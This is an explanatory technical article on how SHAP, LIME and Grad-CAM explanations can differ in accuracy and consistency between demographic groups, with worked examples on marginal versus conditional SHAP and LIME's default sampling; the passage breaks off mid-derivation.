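# How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explanations can differ between demographic groups

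## What the three methods compute, and what counts as a distorted explanation

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining the individual predictions of machine-learning models. A bank's model may put an applicant's chance of repaying a loan at 64 per cent, and a hospital's model may give a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, but neither output includes a reason. SHAP and LIME give each feature of the applicant, such as income or debt, a number called an attribution, which represents its share in the prediction. Grad-CAM colours in the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the score. All three run on a model after it has been trained, so they are called post hoc methods.

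People use these explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction, and sometimes to check a model for discrimination. Both uses become unreliable if the explanations are better for men than for women, or for white patients than for Black patients. Researchers only began to measure such differences systematically around 2022, and they have not agreed on what "unfair explanation" means. Some use the term when a method makes bigger errors for one group, and others use it when similar people get different explanations, which can happen without any error.

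### A loan applicant, explained by SHAP and by LIME

In an invented example, a model scores loan applicants on two features, income and debt. Its average score is 0.50, and it gives one applicant 0.64. SHAP divides the difference of 0.14 between the two features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a standard way of splitting a team's winnings according to each player's contribution. In SHAP, the players are features. A coalition is any set of features whose values are treated as known, and the value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the model's expected score given only those feature values.

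With nothing known, the expected score is the average, 0.50. Say that it is 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone, and of course 0.64 with both. Learning the income first then moves the score by +0.20, and learning it after the debt moves it by +0.24. The Shapley value of income is the average over the two orders, +0.22. For debt the two steps are −0.10 and −0.06, so its attribution is −0.08, and the two attributions add up to 0.14. For any number of features the formula is

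$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature j. The attributions and the average score add up exactly to the model's output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

The model cannot run without a value for the debt, so the formula leaves open how to compute the score "knowing only the income". SHAP takes debt values from a set of reference records, called the background data. Marginal SHAP chooses them without regard to the income, while conditional SHAP uses debts that are likely given the income. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

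LIME goes about the same applicant differently. It generates artificial variants of the applicant, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores, usually a linear one with few terms. The coefficients of this surrogate are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, chose the surrogate that minimises this objective:

$$\min_{g\in G}\;\bigl[\,\Omega(g)+\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

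Here x is the applicant, f is the model being explained, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for instance a cap on the number of features with a non-zero weight. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of x: it adds up the squared differences between the two over the artificial samples, each multiplied by a weight from the locality kernel π_x. Ribeiro and colleagues used π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the applicant to the sample z and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With a small σ only near-copies of the applicant count. With a large one, samples that resemble the applicant very little have a say too.

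This objective does not require the surrogate to return 0.64 for our applicant, so it might return 0.58. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on its own samples and showing the user that estimate.

### A chest X-ray, explained by Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs access to the model's internals, and the model must be a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image work. Its layers produce activation maps, each a grid of values showing how strongly one learned feature responds at each place in the picture. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer because they reasoned that its features are complex enough to represent something meaningful, such as part of an object, while the grid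 still preserves position.

For the pneumonia score, the method calculates how much the score would change if the values in a given map rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get one weight for that map. It adds the maps together using these weights and sets any negative totals to zero, to show only evidence for the diagnosis. Stretching the result over the X-ray gives a heatmap, which might show a red patch on the lower left lung. The patch is blurry because the grid is coarse. It has 14 by 14 cells for the entire image in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues give as examples. *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray study, so warns against reading such a patch as the outline of a lesion.

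### Three situations that look alike

Suppose an auditor lays the explanations for women beside those for men and wants to know whether anything is wrong with them.

Explanations may differ between groups because the model treats the groups differently and the explanations report this correctly. If a linear model takes 0.10 off every woman's score, and half the applicants are women, marginal SHAP shows −0.05 for sex in each woman's explanation and +0.05 in each man's, because it measures from the average. This difference comes from the model, so a method that evened it out would hide discrimination. Explanations can also differ in length for this reason. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model may truly rely on more features for one group than for another, and that forcing the explanations to equal length may then greatly reduce accuracy.

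An explanation can also be less accurate for one group, whatever the model does. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital whose model diagnoses patients partly by irrelevant details such as the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. The explanations for men show this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgment. The explanations for women wrongly list fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the bad model for female patients only and misdiagnose more of them. This is the only case in which the explanation method itself is at fault, and "distortion" here refers only to this case.

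An accurate explanation can also mislead. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where 350 people judged loan applications with the help of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender. The other used the applicant's university, which was a proxy (a feature that carries information about a protected attribute) because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations came from the weights of a logistic regression, so their accuracy didn't depend on how well a surrogate fitted the model. They helped participants notice the unfairness when the model used gender, but had no significant effect on perceived fairness when it used university. In both versions, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women. When the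 researchers disclosed the bias to participants who saw explanations of the university model, those participants recognised the unfairness more often and made fairer decisions.

There is not always a clear line between a distorted explanation and a misread one. Some versions of SHAP give credit to attendance at a women's college because it correlates with sex, even if the model's score depends on sex alone. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses would call that an error. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes attributions to proxies as technically faithful to the model's statistical behaviour but misleading about the source of the discrimination. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions of this kind, so anyone who calls an explanation inaccurate has to say by what standard.

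### Fidelity, stability and sparsity

The usual standard is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the model it explains. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) stress that fidelity compares the explanation with the model, not with the true outcome, and ignores whether the model is fair. An explanation of an unfair model can therefore have perfect fidelity.

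Studies differ in how they score the match between an explanation and the model. Balagopalan and colleagues count how often the surrogate and the model produce the same decision. Dai and colleagues look at the features the explanation ranks highest. For a linear model, they count how many of the explanation's top five features are also among the model's five most important. For other models, they add a little random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and measure how much the prediction changes. It should hardly change if those features are unimportant.

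This choice matters a lot for SHAP. Its attributions sum to the model's output by construction, so as long as it uses all the features, it agrees with the model for every person in every group, even when it credits the wrong features. Counting agreements therefore cannot detect this error, but the noise test can, at least in principle.

Grad-CAM heatmaps can be tested by covering parts of the image and watching how the network's score changes, since there is no surrogate model whose decisions could be compared with the network's. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heatmaps with maps made this way. Medical studies often rely on clinicians' judgement instead. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified X-rays and found that 95 per cent corresponded at least partly to the region where they expected the abnormality. That figure measures agreement with the clinicians,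 and a heatmap could pass their review even if the network was using something else in the picture.

Studies often report stability and sparsity alongside fidelity. Stability is the degree to which similar cases get similar explanations. Dai and colleagues measure it by adding slight noise to a person's features, recomputing the explanation, and averaging the total change in the attributions. Sparsity is the use of few features, which they measure by counting the attributions that exceed a small threshold. A gap between groups on either measure could come from the explanation method or from the model, whereas fidelity comes closest to isolating the method's own error. Explanations may be unstable for one group because the model's own scores change sharply with small changes in that group's features, and they may be long because the model uses many features.

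Balagopalan and colleagues define two ways to compare fidelity across groups. Write F for the average fidelity over everyone and F_j for the average within group j. The maximum fidelity gap from average is

$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j)$$

and the mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups, for G groups, is

$$\Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left|F_j-F_k\right|$$

For example, a set of 1,000 applicants might have 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. If the surrogate matches the model's decision for 864 people in A (96 per cent) and 80 in B (80 per cent), it agrees with the model 94.4 per cent of the time overall. The maximum gap from average is then 94.4 − 80 = 14.4 points. With only two groups, the mean gap is the difference between them, 96 − 80 = 16 points.

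The gap from average depends on the sizes of the groups. With two groups, it equals the difference between them multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population, here 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 points. If the groups were the same size, the gap would be 8 points. If the badly served group made up 90 per cent of applicants, it would be 1.6 points, even though nobody in that group would be better off. This can matter in practice because Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group is not always the minority.

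The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B. Of the 20 disagreements in B, 14 are people whom the surrogate approves and the model refuses, and 6 are the reverse. The 36 disagreements in A split evenly. The surrogate then approves 60 per cent of A and 58 per cent of B, which reduces the model's ten-point gap to two points. If the errors in B had also split evenly, the agreement rate there would still be 80 per cent, but the surrogate would reproduce the full ten-point gap. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's approval gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. A distorted explanation can therefore conceal unequal treatment by the model, depending on the direction of the errors.

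### Similar people, similar explanations

Popoola and Sheppard start from a different idea, which they call conditional invariance. An explanation method E is fair if, for any two groups a and b,

$$\text{distribution of }E\text{ given }(R=r,\;A=a)\;=\;\text{distribution of }E\text{ given }(R=r,\;A=b)$$

A is the protected attribute, and R stands for the task-relevant features, meaning all features except the protected attribute and its proxies. The equality has to hold for every combination of values r. For example, among applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record, the distribution of explanations should be the same for women and men. The condition compares distributions because applicants who match on these features may still differ in others, such as where they went to college.

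Fidelity compares an explanation with the model, whereas conditional invariance compares explanations with one another, so either can fail while the other holds. If a model deducts 0.10 from anyone who attended a women's college, a perfect explanation method will show the deduction, and there will be no fidelity gap. But women will then receive different explanations from men with the same income and debts, so the invariance condition will fail because of the model. In Popoola and Sheppard's example, two loan applicants differ only in their group and both get the loan, but one explanation penalises debt more heavily. They likewise conclude that the model is biased in its procedure.

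If the explanations of the same model cover only income and debt, to keep them short, people with equal incomes and debts get equal explanations and the condition holds. But it holds because the explanations leave out the discriminatory deduction of 0.10 for every graduate of a women's college, and nearly all the people whose explanations contain this error are women.

The standards can also disagree in a subtler way, where it is harder to say which is right. Suppose LIME works equally well for any two people with the same finances, but works badly for everyone with an irregular income. The surrogate agrees with the model for 98 per cent of people with steady incomes and 70 per cent of the rest. If a tenth of group A and six tenths of group B have irregular incomes, average fidelity is 95.2 per cent for A and 81.2 per cent for B, a gap of 14 points without any difference between similar people.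 Although one could say that B is not being singled out, its members still get worse explanations on average, which seems more relevant to someone who has to act on one.

The invariance condition also depends on a judgment about which features are proxies. If the bank decides that choice of college is relevant to repayment, graduates of different colleges no longer count as alike, and the college example no longer violates the condition, even though the model and the explanations haven't changed.

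Testing the condition on real data requires a further assumption, because each real person belongs to only one of the groups. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposed a metric that compares the attributions of similar people in different groups. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the procedure, which pairs people with their closest counterparts in the other group and compares the two sets of explanations. A score close to 1 is taken as a sign that the model decides fairly. This interpretation assumes that the explanations are equally faithful for both groups. If LIME approximates the model poorly for group B, the explanations within a pair can differ even though the model treats both people alike, so a low score is evidence of unfairness only if a fidelity gap has been ruled out.

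## Theory: SHAP when features are correlated

Marginal and conditional SHAP agree when features are independent, but income, debt, age and education rarely are. When features are correlated, the two versions can credit different features for the same score. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which version is right. The choice matters for comparisons between groups because some of the possible errors mostly affect small groups.

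### Two answers for one linear model

Suppose the model's score is b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. If the features are jointly normal, people with a given x₁ have an average x₂ of r·x₁, and people with a given x₂ have an average x₁ of r·x₂. With r = 0.5, for example, people two standard deviations above the mean on one feature are on average one standard deviation above the mean on the other.

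SHAP uses the expected score for every set of known features. Marginal SHAP replaces an unknown feature with its overall average, which is 0. For a linear model, this gives the same result as averaging the scores over many filled-in values. Conditional SHAP instead uses the unknown feature's average given the known feature.

| Known features | Expected score, marginal SHAP | Expected score, conditional SHAP |
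|---|---|---|
| none | b₀ | b₀ |
| x₁ | b₀ + b₁x₁ | b₀ + b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ |
| x₂ | b₀ + b₂x₂ | b₀ + b₂x₂ + r·b₁x₂ |
| both | b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

The attribution of feature 1 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In marginal SHAP it adds b₁x₁ both times, so its attribution is b₁x₁. In conditional SHAP it adds b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ when it comes first and b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂ when it comes second. The average is

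$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2)$$

Feature 1 gains credit for the information it carries about feature 2 and loses credit for the information feature 2 carries about it. Feature 2's attribution contains the same correction with the opposite sign, so the total stays the same. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives a more general form for features that are not standardized.

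If a model has coefficients of 2 and 3 and a person has a value of 1 on both features, marginal SHAP gives attributions of 2 and 3 at any correlation. Conditional SHAP gives 2.25 and 2.75 when r is 0.5. When r is 1, it divides the credit equally whatever the coefficients are, so each feature gets 2.5.

### A feature the model never uses

If b₂ = 0, the model ignores feature 2, and marginal SHAP gives it an attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP gives it (r/2)·b₁x₂, which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated or the person is average on feature 2.

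Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this with health records of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no importance. Conditional SHAP gave it some, because it correlates with the features the model used, and gave those features correspondingly less.

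This looks less like a mistake when feature 2 is a protected attribute and feature 1 is its proxy. Suppose a bank has removed sex from its model but kept a feature that correlates with sex at 0.8. The proxy's coefficient is 0.10, and an applicant has a standardized value of 1 for both features. Marginal SHAP gives the proxy 0.10 and sex 0, while conditional SHAP gives the proxy 0.06 and sex 0.04. The formula holds even though sex takes only two values, because with b₂ = 0 it needs only the average of the proxy for each sex. An auditor who looks up sex in the marginal explanation finds a zero, even if the bank chose the proxy because it tracks sex.

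In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues produced such a zero on purpose. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the records. Marginal SHAP gave sex an average importance of zero in the new network, while conditional SHAP explained the two networks in much the same way. Because the networks agreed on nearly every record, sex probably still mattered to the new network's predictions.

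But an auditor can't use conditional SHAP to find out whether a model uses sex. The 0.04 in the bank example depends only on the correlation, the proxy's coefficient and the applicant's own value. Shoe size would get the same 0.04 if it were equally correlated with the proxy. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to check whether a model depends on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post hoc method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly, because that is a causal question and needs causal assumptions.

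### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute goes back to the original SHAP paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional expectations but then assumed independent features to simplify the calculation. Their Kernel SHAP algorithm, which works with any model, therefore computes marginal SHAP. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that this approximation could make explanations very wrong when features are strongly dependent, even for a linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional version.

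Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP in the direction that Aas and colleagues had taken. Their argument is causal. A person's income and debt may be correlated, but the model takes them as separate inputs, so an engineer can change the income without changing the debt. To find out how an input affects the output, one sets that input and lets the others vary as they usually do. Averaging the output over the others gives the marginal expectation. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the model.

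In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value, 0 and 1 are equally common, and the model outputs the first feature. For a person with a 1 on both, the output is 1, while the average output is 0.5. Marginal SHAP assigns the whole 0.5 difference to the first feature. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.25 to each feature, although changing the second would not affect the output.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires that a feature the model does not refer to gets zero attribution. Shapley's original theory has a rule of the same name, but it applies to the coalition values, which depend on the data as well as the model. Conditional SHAP can therefore satisfy Shapley's rule and still credit an unused feature. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients.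 The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that someone who has rightly excluded a feature from a model for fairness could be led to believe that the model is sensitive to it.

The other camp wants explanations to reflect what a feature reveals, whether or not the model uses it directly. Frye and colleagues argue that any model can be rewritten in forms that look different but give the same score to every realistic person. Conditional SHAP gives all these forms the same explanation because it considers only realistic cases, whereas marginal SHAP can give each form a different one. If the model is also very accurate, conditional SHAP values describe how well each feature predicts the real outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, using ten yes-or-no features to predict whether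 a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on every subset of the features, 1,024 in all, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

Chen and colleagues, who gave the two positions their names, think that the choice depends on the purpose. They call it being true to the model when the attributions should reflect how a particular model behaves, and being true to the data when they should reflect correlations in the world. For a rejected loan applicant they recommend marginal SHAP. They trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. For scientific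 discovery they recommend conditional SHAP. They simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, and trained a sparse model that tended to pick one gene from each correlated cluster. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. (They got a similar benefit by combining marginal SHAP with a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of hours.)

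These experiments can't settle the dispute, because most of them judge the methods by a measure that favors one of them. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the amount that marginal SHAP assigned to it, so the marginal ranking was bound to do well on the loan data. Janzing and colleagues measured errors against the same quantity, while Aas and colleagues measured them against the true conditional values and found smaller errors for conditional SHAP. The gene experiment is fairer in this respect, since the 40 genes were known independently of either formula, but it tests whether the explanations identify facts about the world rather than about the model.

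*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) rejects both versions as a general measure of importance and calls the choice between them a catch-22. Marginal SHAP requires running the model on inputs that can't exist. Suppose a model has three features and the third is the product of the other two, as often happens when analysts construct extra features. Marginal SHAP will combine one person's first two values with someone else's product. The training data contained no such records, but the model's outputs for them still go into the explanation.

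Conditional SHAP has a different problem, because its attributions depend on which features the analyst includes. In the earlier example of a model that deducts 0.10 from every woman's score, sex got −0.05 in each woman's explanation. Conditional SHAP gives the same figure if sex is unrelated to the other features. If the analyst then adds a column that matches sex perfectly, without changing any of the scores, conditional SHAP gives −0.025 each to sex and the new column. An auditor who looks only at the attribution for sex would find half as much discrimination as before. Kumar and colleagues also show that if the duplicated feature is correlated with the rest, the attributions of the other features change too.

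Heskes and colleagues offer a causal answer to this objection. Their causal Shapley values fill in the unknown features with the values they would have if someone had changed the known feature. Sex then gets part of the credit if it influences which college people attend and the model uses only the college, but none if it merely shares a common cause with the feature the model uses. The analyst has to supply at least a partial causal ordering of the features, which people often disagree about in discrimination cases. *cc-Shapley* (2026) similarly claims in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "Needs Causal Context".

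Recent work has not ended the disagreement. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and sets the marginal one aside. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) considers both useful. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, and computes both versions in a test of equal treatment on US census data. In practice, most people get marginal SHAP whether or not they chose it. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available software and found that almost all of it computes only marginal values. One common algorithm for decision trees is meant to estimate conditional values, but they report that it is often severely biased.

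### Groups with different averages

Explanations can differ between groups for at least three reasons related to how SHAP fills in unknown features, and the two camps judge these reasons differently. In the examples below, 90 per cent of the background data come from a majority group and 10 per cent from a minority.

Average SHAP attributions can differ between groups even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose a linear model gives income a coefficient of b, and average income on some scale is 0 in the majority and −1 in the minority. If the minority makes up 10% of the background data, the background average is −0.1. SHAP multiplies b by each person's distance from that average, so the attribution of income averages +0.1·b in the majority and −0.9·b in the minority.

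Neither camp has reason to call this an error. Both versions of SHAP give the same numbers when income is independent of the other features, and the numbers correctly reflect how low incomes pull the minority's scores down. Janzing and colleagues explicitly defend the principle that a value further from its mean contributes more to an unusual output. Each person's attributions sum to their score minus the overall average, so the group differences in average attribution, added over all the features, equal the difference in average score. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) build on this kind of decomposition in *Shapley meets Rawls* to find the sources of unequal outcomes. On US census data, most of the five attribution rules they tried showed age and weekly hours counting against women, and marital status against men.

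The model uses the same income coefficient, b, for everyone, but the minority's average attribution is nine times as large as the majority's. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model gives income nine times as much weight when it scores minority applicants. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that SHAP measures the effect of a feature's difference from its mean, not the effect of changing the feature by one unit. They suggest dividing each attribution by that difference, which here gives b for both the majority (0.1·b/0.1) and the minority (−0.9·b/−0.9). The misreading is common, and they found that 42 per cent of 150 business papers using SHAP or LIME treated the explanations as facts about the data.

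The size of each group's attribution also depends on who is in the background data. With equal numbers from both groups, the averages would be +0.5·b and −0.5·b. The gap would still be b, but the majority's explanations would give income five times as much weight as before. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the choice of reference is part of the question. "Why did she score below the average applicant?" and "Why did she score below the average woman?" have different correct answers.

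### Records spliced from two groups

Marginal SHAP creates artificial records by combining some of a person's values with the remaining values of a background record. With background data that is 90 per cent majority, minority members are combined with someone from the other group 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for majority members. If the groups differ in which combinations of values occur, minority members' explanations will depend more often on combinations that no real person has.

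This does no harm for a linear model, since only the averages of the filled-in values matter, but it can do a lot of harm for other models. In an extreme hypothetical case, every majority applicant earns a salary and has a mortgage, and every minority applicant is paid hourly and rents. The model has learned sensible scores for these two combinations, but its scores for the other two, which no applicant has, are arbitrary.

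| Pay and housing | Who has this combination | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, mortgage | majority | 0.60 |
| Hourly pay, rent | minority | 0.40 |
| Hourly pay, mortgage | nobody | 0.90 |
| Salary, rent | nobody | 0.10 |

The average score is 0.58, but one minority applicant scores 0.40. If we know only that the applicant is paid hourly, marginal SHAP fills in a mortgage 90 per cent of the time and rent 10 per cent of the time, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85. If we know only that the applicant rents, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13. Averaging over the two orders gives hourly pay an attribution of +0.27 and renting −0.45. The applicant would read that hourly pay had helped a great deal, although nobody with hourly pay scores above 0.40.

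For a majority applicant, the same calculation gives −0.03 for the salary and +0.05 for the mortgage. If the model instead scored both impossible combinations at 0.50, the minority applicant's attributions would become −0.09 each, and the majority applicant's +0.01 each. No real person's score would change, but the minority attributions would move by 0.36 each and the majority attributions by 0.04 each. Conditional SHAP gives −0.09 and +0.01 with either set of scores, because it never combines hourly pay with a mortgage.

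Real groups overlap far more than those in the example, so many of the artificial records will be plausible. Combining the records of two members of the same group can also produce an implausible record if the features are correlated within that group. The nine-to-one ratio is therefore specific to the example and is not an estimate for a typical dataset.

Frye and colleagues showed how serious the problem can be for unusual cases, using a simulation that did not involve demographic groups. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the records all the features moved together, and in the other 1 per cent the first five went the opposite way. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation had to give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do so in a quarter of explanations when the data had very little noise,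 and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Its splicing had itself created outliers, even from sets of features that contained nothing unusual. Conditional SHAP failed much less often. The outliers in this simulation were defined by breaking the usual correlations, so marginal SHAP would probably fail less often for minority members in an ordinary dataset.

Splicing is an error if explanations are meant to be true to the data, and it mostly affects the minority. On the strict true-to-model view it is not an error, because the model really does give 0.90 to hourly pay with a mortgage, and +0.27 correctly summarises how the program responds when someone changes its inputs independently. That is useful to an engineer testing the program, but offers little to an applicant who wants to know why people like her get low scores. Chen and colleagues, who mostly favour marginal SHAP for explaining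 models, acknowledge the difficulty and hope that future models can use independent underlying factors, so that changing one doesn't produce unrealistic people. Reliance on unrealistic inputs also makes SHAP open to manipulation.

### Correlations that differ between groups

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible records, but it requires an estimate of how the features are related, which may differ between groups. Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the data, and two features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, with a correlation of 0.8 in the majority and 0 in the minority. In the combined data the correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72.

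Suppose the model uses only feature 1 (b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0) and a person has x₂ = 2. The unused feature 2 then gets an attribution of (r/2)·b₁x₂ = r. With the pooled correlation, this is 0.72 for everyone with that value. Judged by each group's own correlation, it should be 0.80 for majority members and 0 for minority members, so the pooled attribution is 0.08 too low for the majority and 0.72 too high for the minority. The attribution of feature 1 is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. For a minority member with x₁ = 1, it is 0.28 when it should be 1, even though feature 1 is the only feature the model uses.

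The error is nine times as large for the minority because the majority has nine times as much weight in the pooled correlation. With equal group sizes, the error would be 0.40 for each group, an overestimate for one and an underestimate for the other.

On the true-to-data view, 0.72 is the right correlation to use if an analyst knows a person's x₂ but not their group, and the wrong one if the explanation is supposed to reflect how features are correlated among people like the applicant. Adding group membership as a feature helps only partly, because the formula then averages over orderings in which the group is already known and orderings in which it isn't. The minority member's attribution for the unused feature falls from 0.72 to 0.48, and group membership gets −0.24, although the model doesn't use that either.

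A small group also provides fewer records for estimating its correlations. Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case. The most direct way to compute conditional SHAP is to average the model's scores over the records that match a person on the known features. If none of the person's values occurs elsewhere in the data, every feature gets the same attribution, however differently the model treats them. Looser matching avoids this, but they found that the attributions then depend on how loose the matching is, and there is no obvious way to choose that.

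On the true-to-model view, differing correlations cause no error in marginal SHAP for this linear model, because marginal SHAP doesn't use them. Conditional SHAP should give an unused feature zero, but the pooled value is off by 0.72 in both groups. Estimating the correlation separately for each group would correct the minority's attribution to 0 but raise the majority's to 0.80, creating a gap in accuracy between the groups. On the true-to-data view, the same change would close such a gap.

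## Theory: LIME's locality kernel and people far from the average

Like SHAP, LIME explains a score by running the model on artificial records, but it gives more weight to records that resemble the person. With the usual settings, records typical of the majority still count for a lot in explanations for people unlike the majority, even though the weighting should make them count for little. This happens because the standard software draws its artificial records without regard to where the person falls in the data, and the kernel that sets the weights is so wide that very dissimilar records keep much of their weight.

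### The default settings

The documentation for Ribeiro's Python implementation of LIME describes a version for tables of data, such as loan applications. It generates 5,000 samples, each an artificial applicant in this example. The package first divides every numeric feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training records. For each artificial applicant, it picks an income bin at random and then a value within that bin, and does the same for other numeric features such as debt and age. For a categorical feature, such as type of housing, it picks each category as often as it occurs in the training data. It draws every feature separately, so an artificial applicant's income is independent of their debt.

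The package then compares each artificial applicant with the real one. A feature counts as 1 if both fall into the same bin or category, and as 0 if they don't. The squared distance D² is the number of features on which they differ. In the source code of LIME, the weight is

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2w^2}\right),\qquad w=0.75\sqrt{d}$$

where d is the number of features. This is the kernel from the original paper with an extra factor of two.

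Finally, the package fits the surrogate to the model's scores by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. The surrogate's inputs are the ones and zeros, so the coefficient for debt represents the effect of having a debt in this range rather than another. An explanation contains at most ten features by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, the package adds features to the surrogate one at a time. Otherwise it fits a surrogate with all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

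If users turn the bins off, the package draws each numeric feature from a normal distribution with the training mean and standard deviation, measures distance in standard deviations, and fits the surrogate to the values themselves. Users can also centre the samples on the person instead of the training mean, but this option is off by default, and in the source code it has no effect while the bins are on.

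### How the majority shapes the defaults

If 90 per cent of the training records come from one group, that group largely determines the means, standard deviations, quartiles and category frequencies. Suppose incomes are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but the minority's average is 1.5 standard deviations lower. The bin for the lowest quarter of all incomes then contains about 74 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of the majority, which is spread over all four bins.

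Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that LIME gives two people the same explanation, apart from random variation in the sampling, if they fall into the same bins on every feature. This holds even if the model scores them very differently.

For example, suppose a model ignores debt until it is two standard deviations above the average, and then deducts 0.20 from the score for each further standard deviation. An applicant at three standard deviations loses 0.20, and an applicant at one loses nothing. If debts are normally distributed, both applicants are in the top bin. Few of the artificial debts in that bin are above two standard deviations, so LIME gives both applicants a coefficient of about −0.003 for debt. This is nearly right for the applicant with the smaller debt, but it misses almost all of the other applicant's deduction. If very large debts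 are more common in the minority, a larger share of its members will get an inaccurate explanation.

Category frequencies have a similar effect. Suppose a minority applicant belongs to three categories, for language, housing and type of job, that each contain 5 per cent of the training records. LIME draws the three features separately, so the expected number of matches on all three among 5,000 artificial applicants is less than one (5,000 × 0.05³). An applicant in the 95 per cent category for each feature has about 4,300 matches. The minority applicant's surrogate therefore contains almost no information about how the model treats people with this combination of categories.

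The LIME package's roadmap (Ribeiro, 2016) lists better ways to sample around a person in tabular data as future work, and mentions conditional sampling as a possibility.

### Ten features without bins

The effect of the kernel is easiest to calculate with the bins off. Take ten features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. LIME draws its samples z from a normal distribution around 0, and weights them by their distance from the person x. Multiplying the density of the samples by the kernel gives another normal curve:

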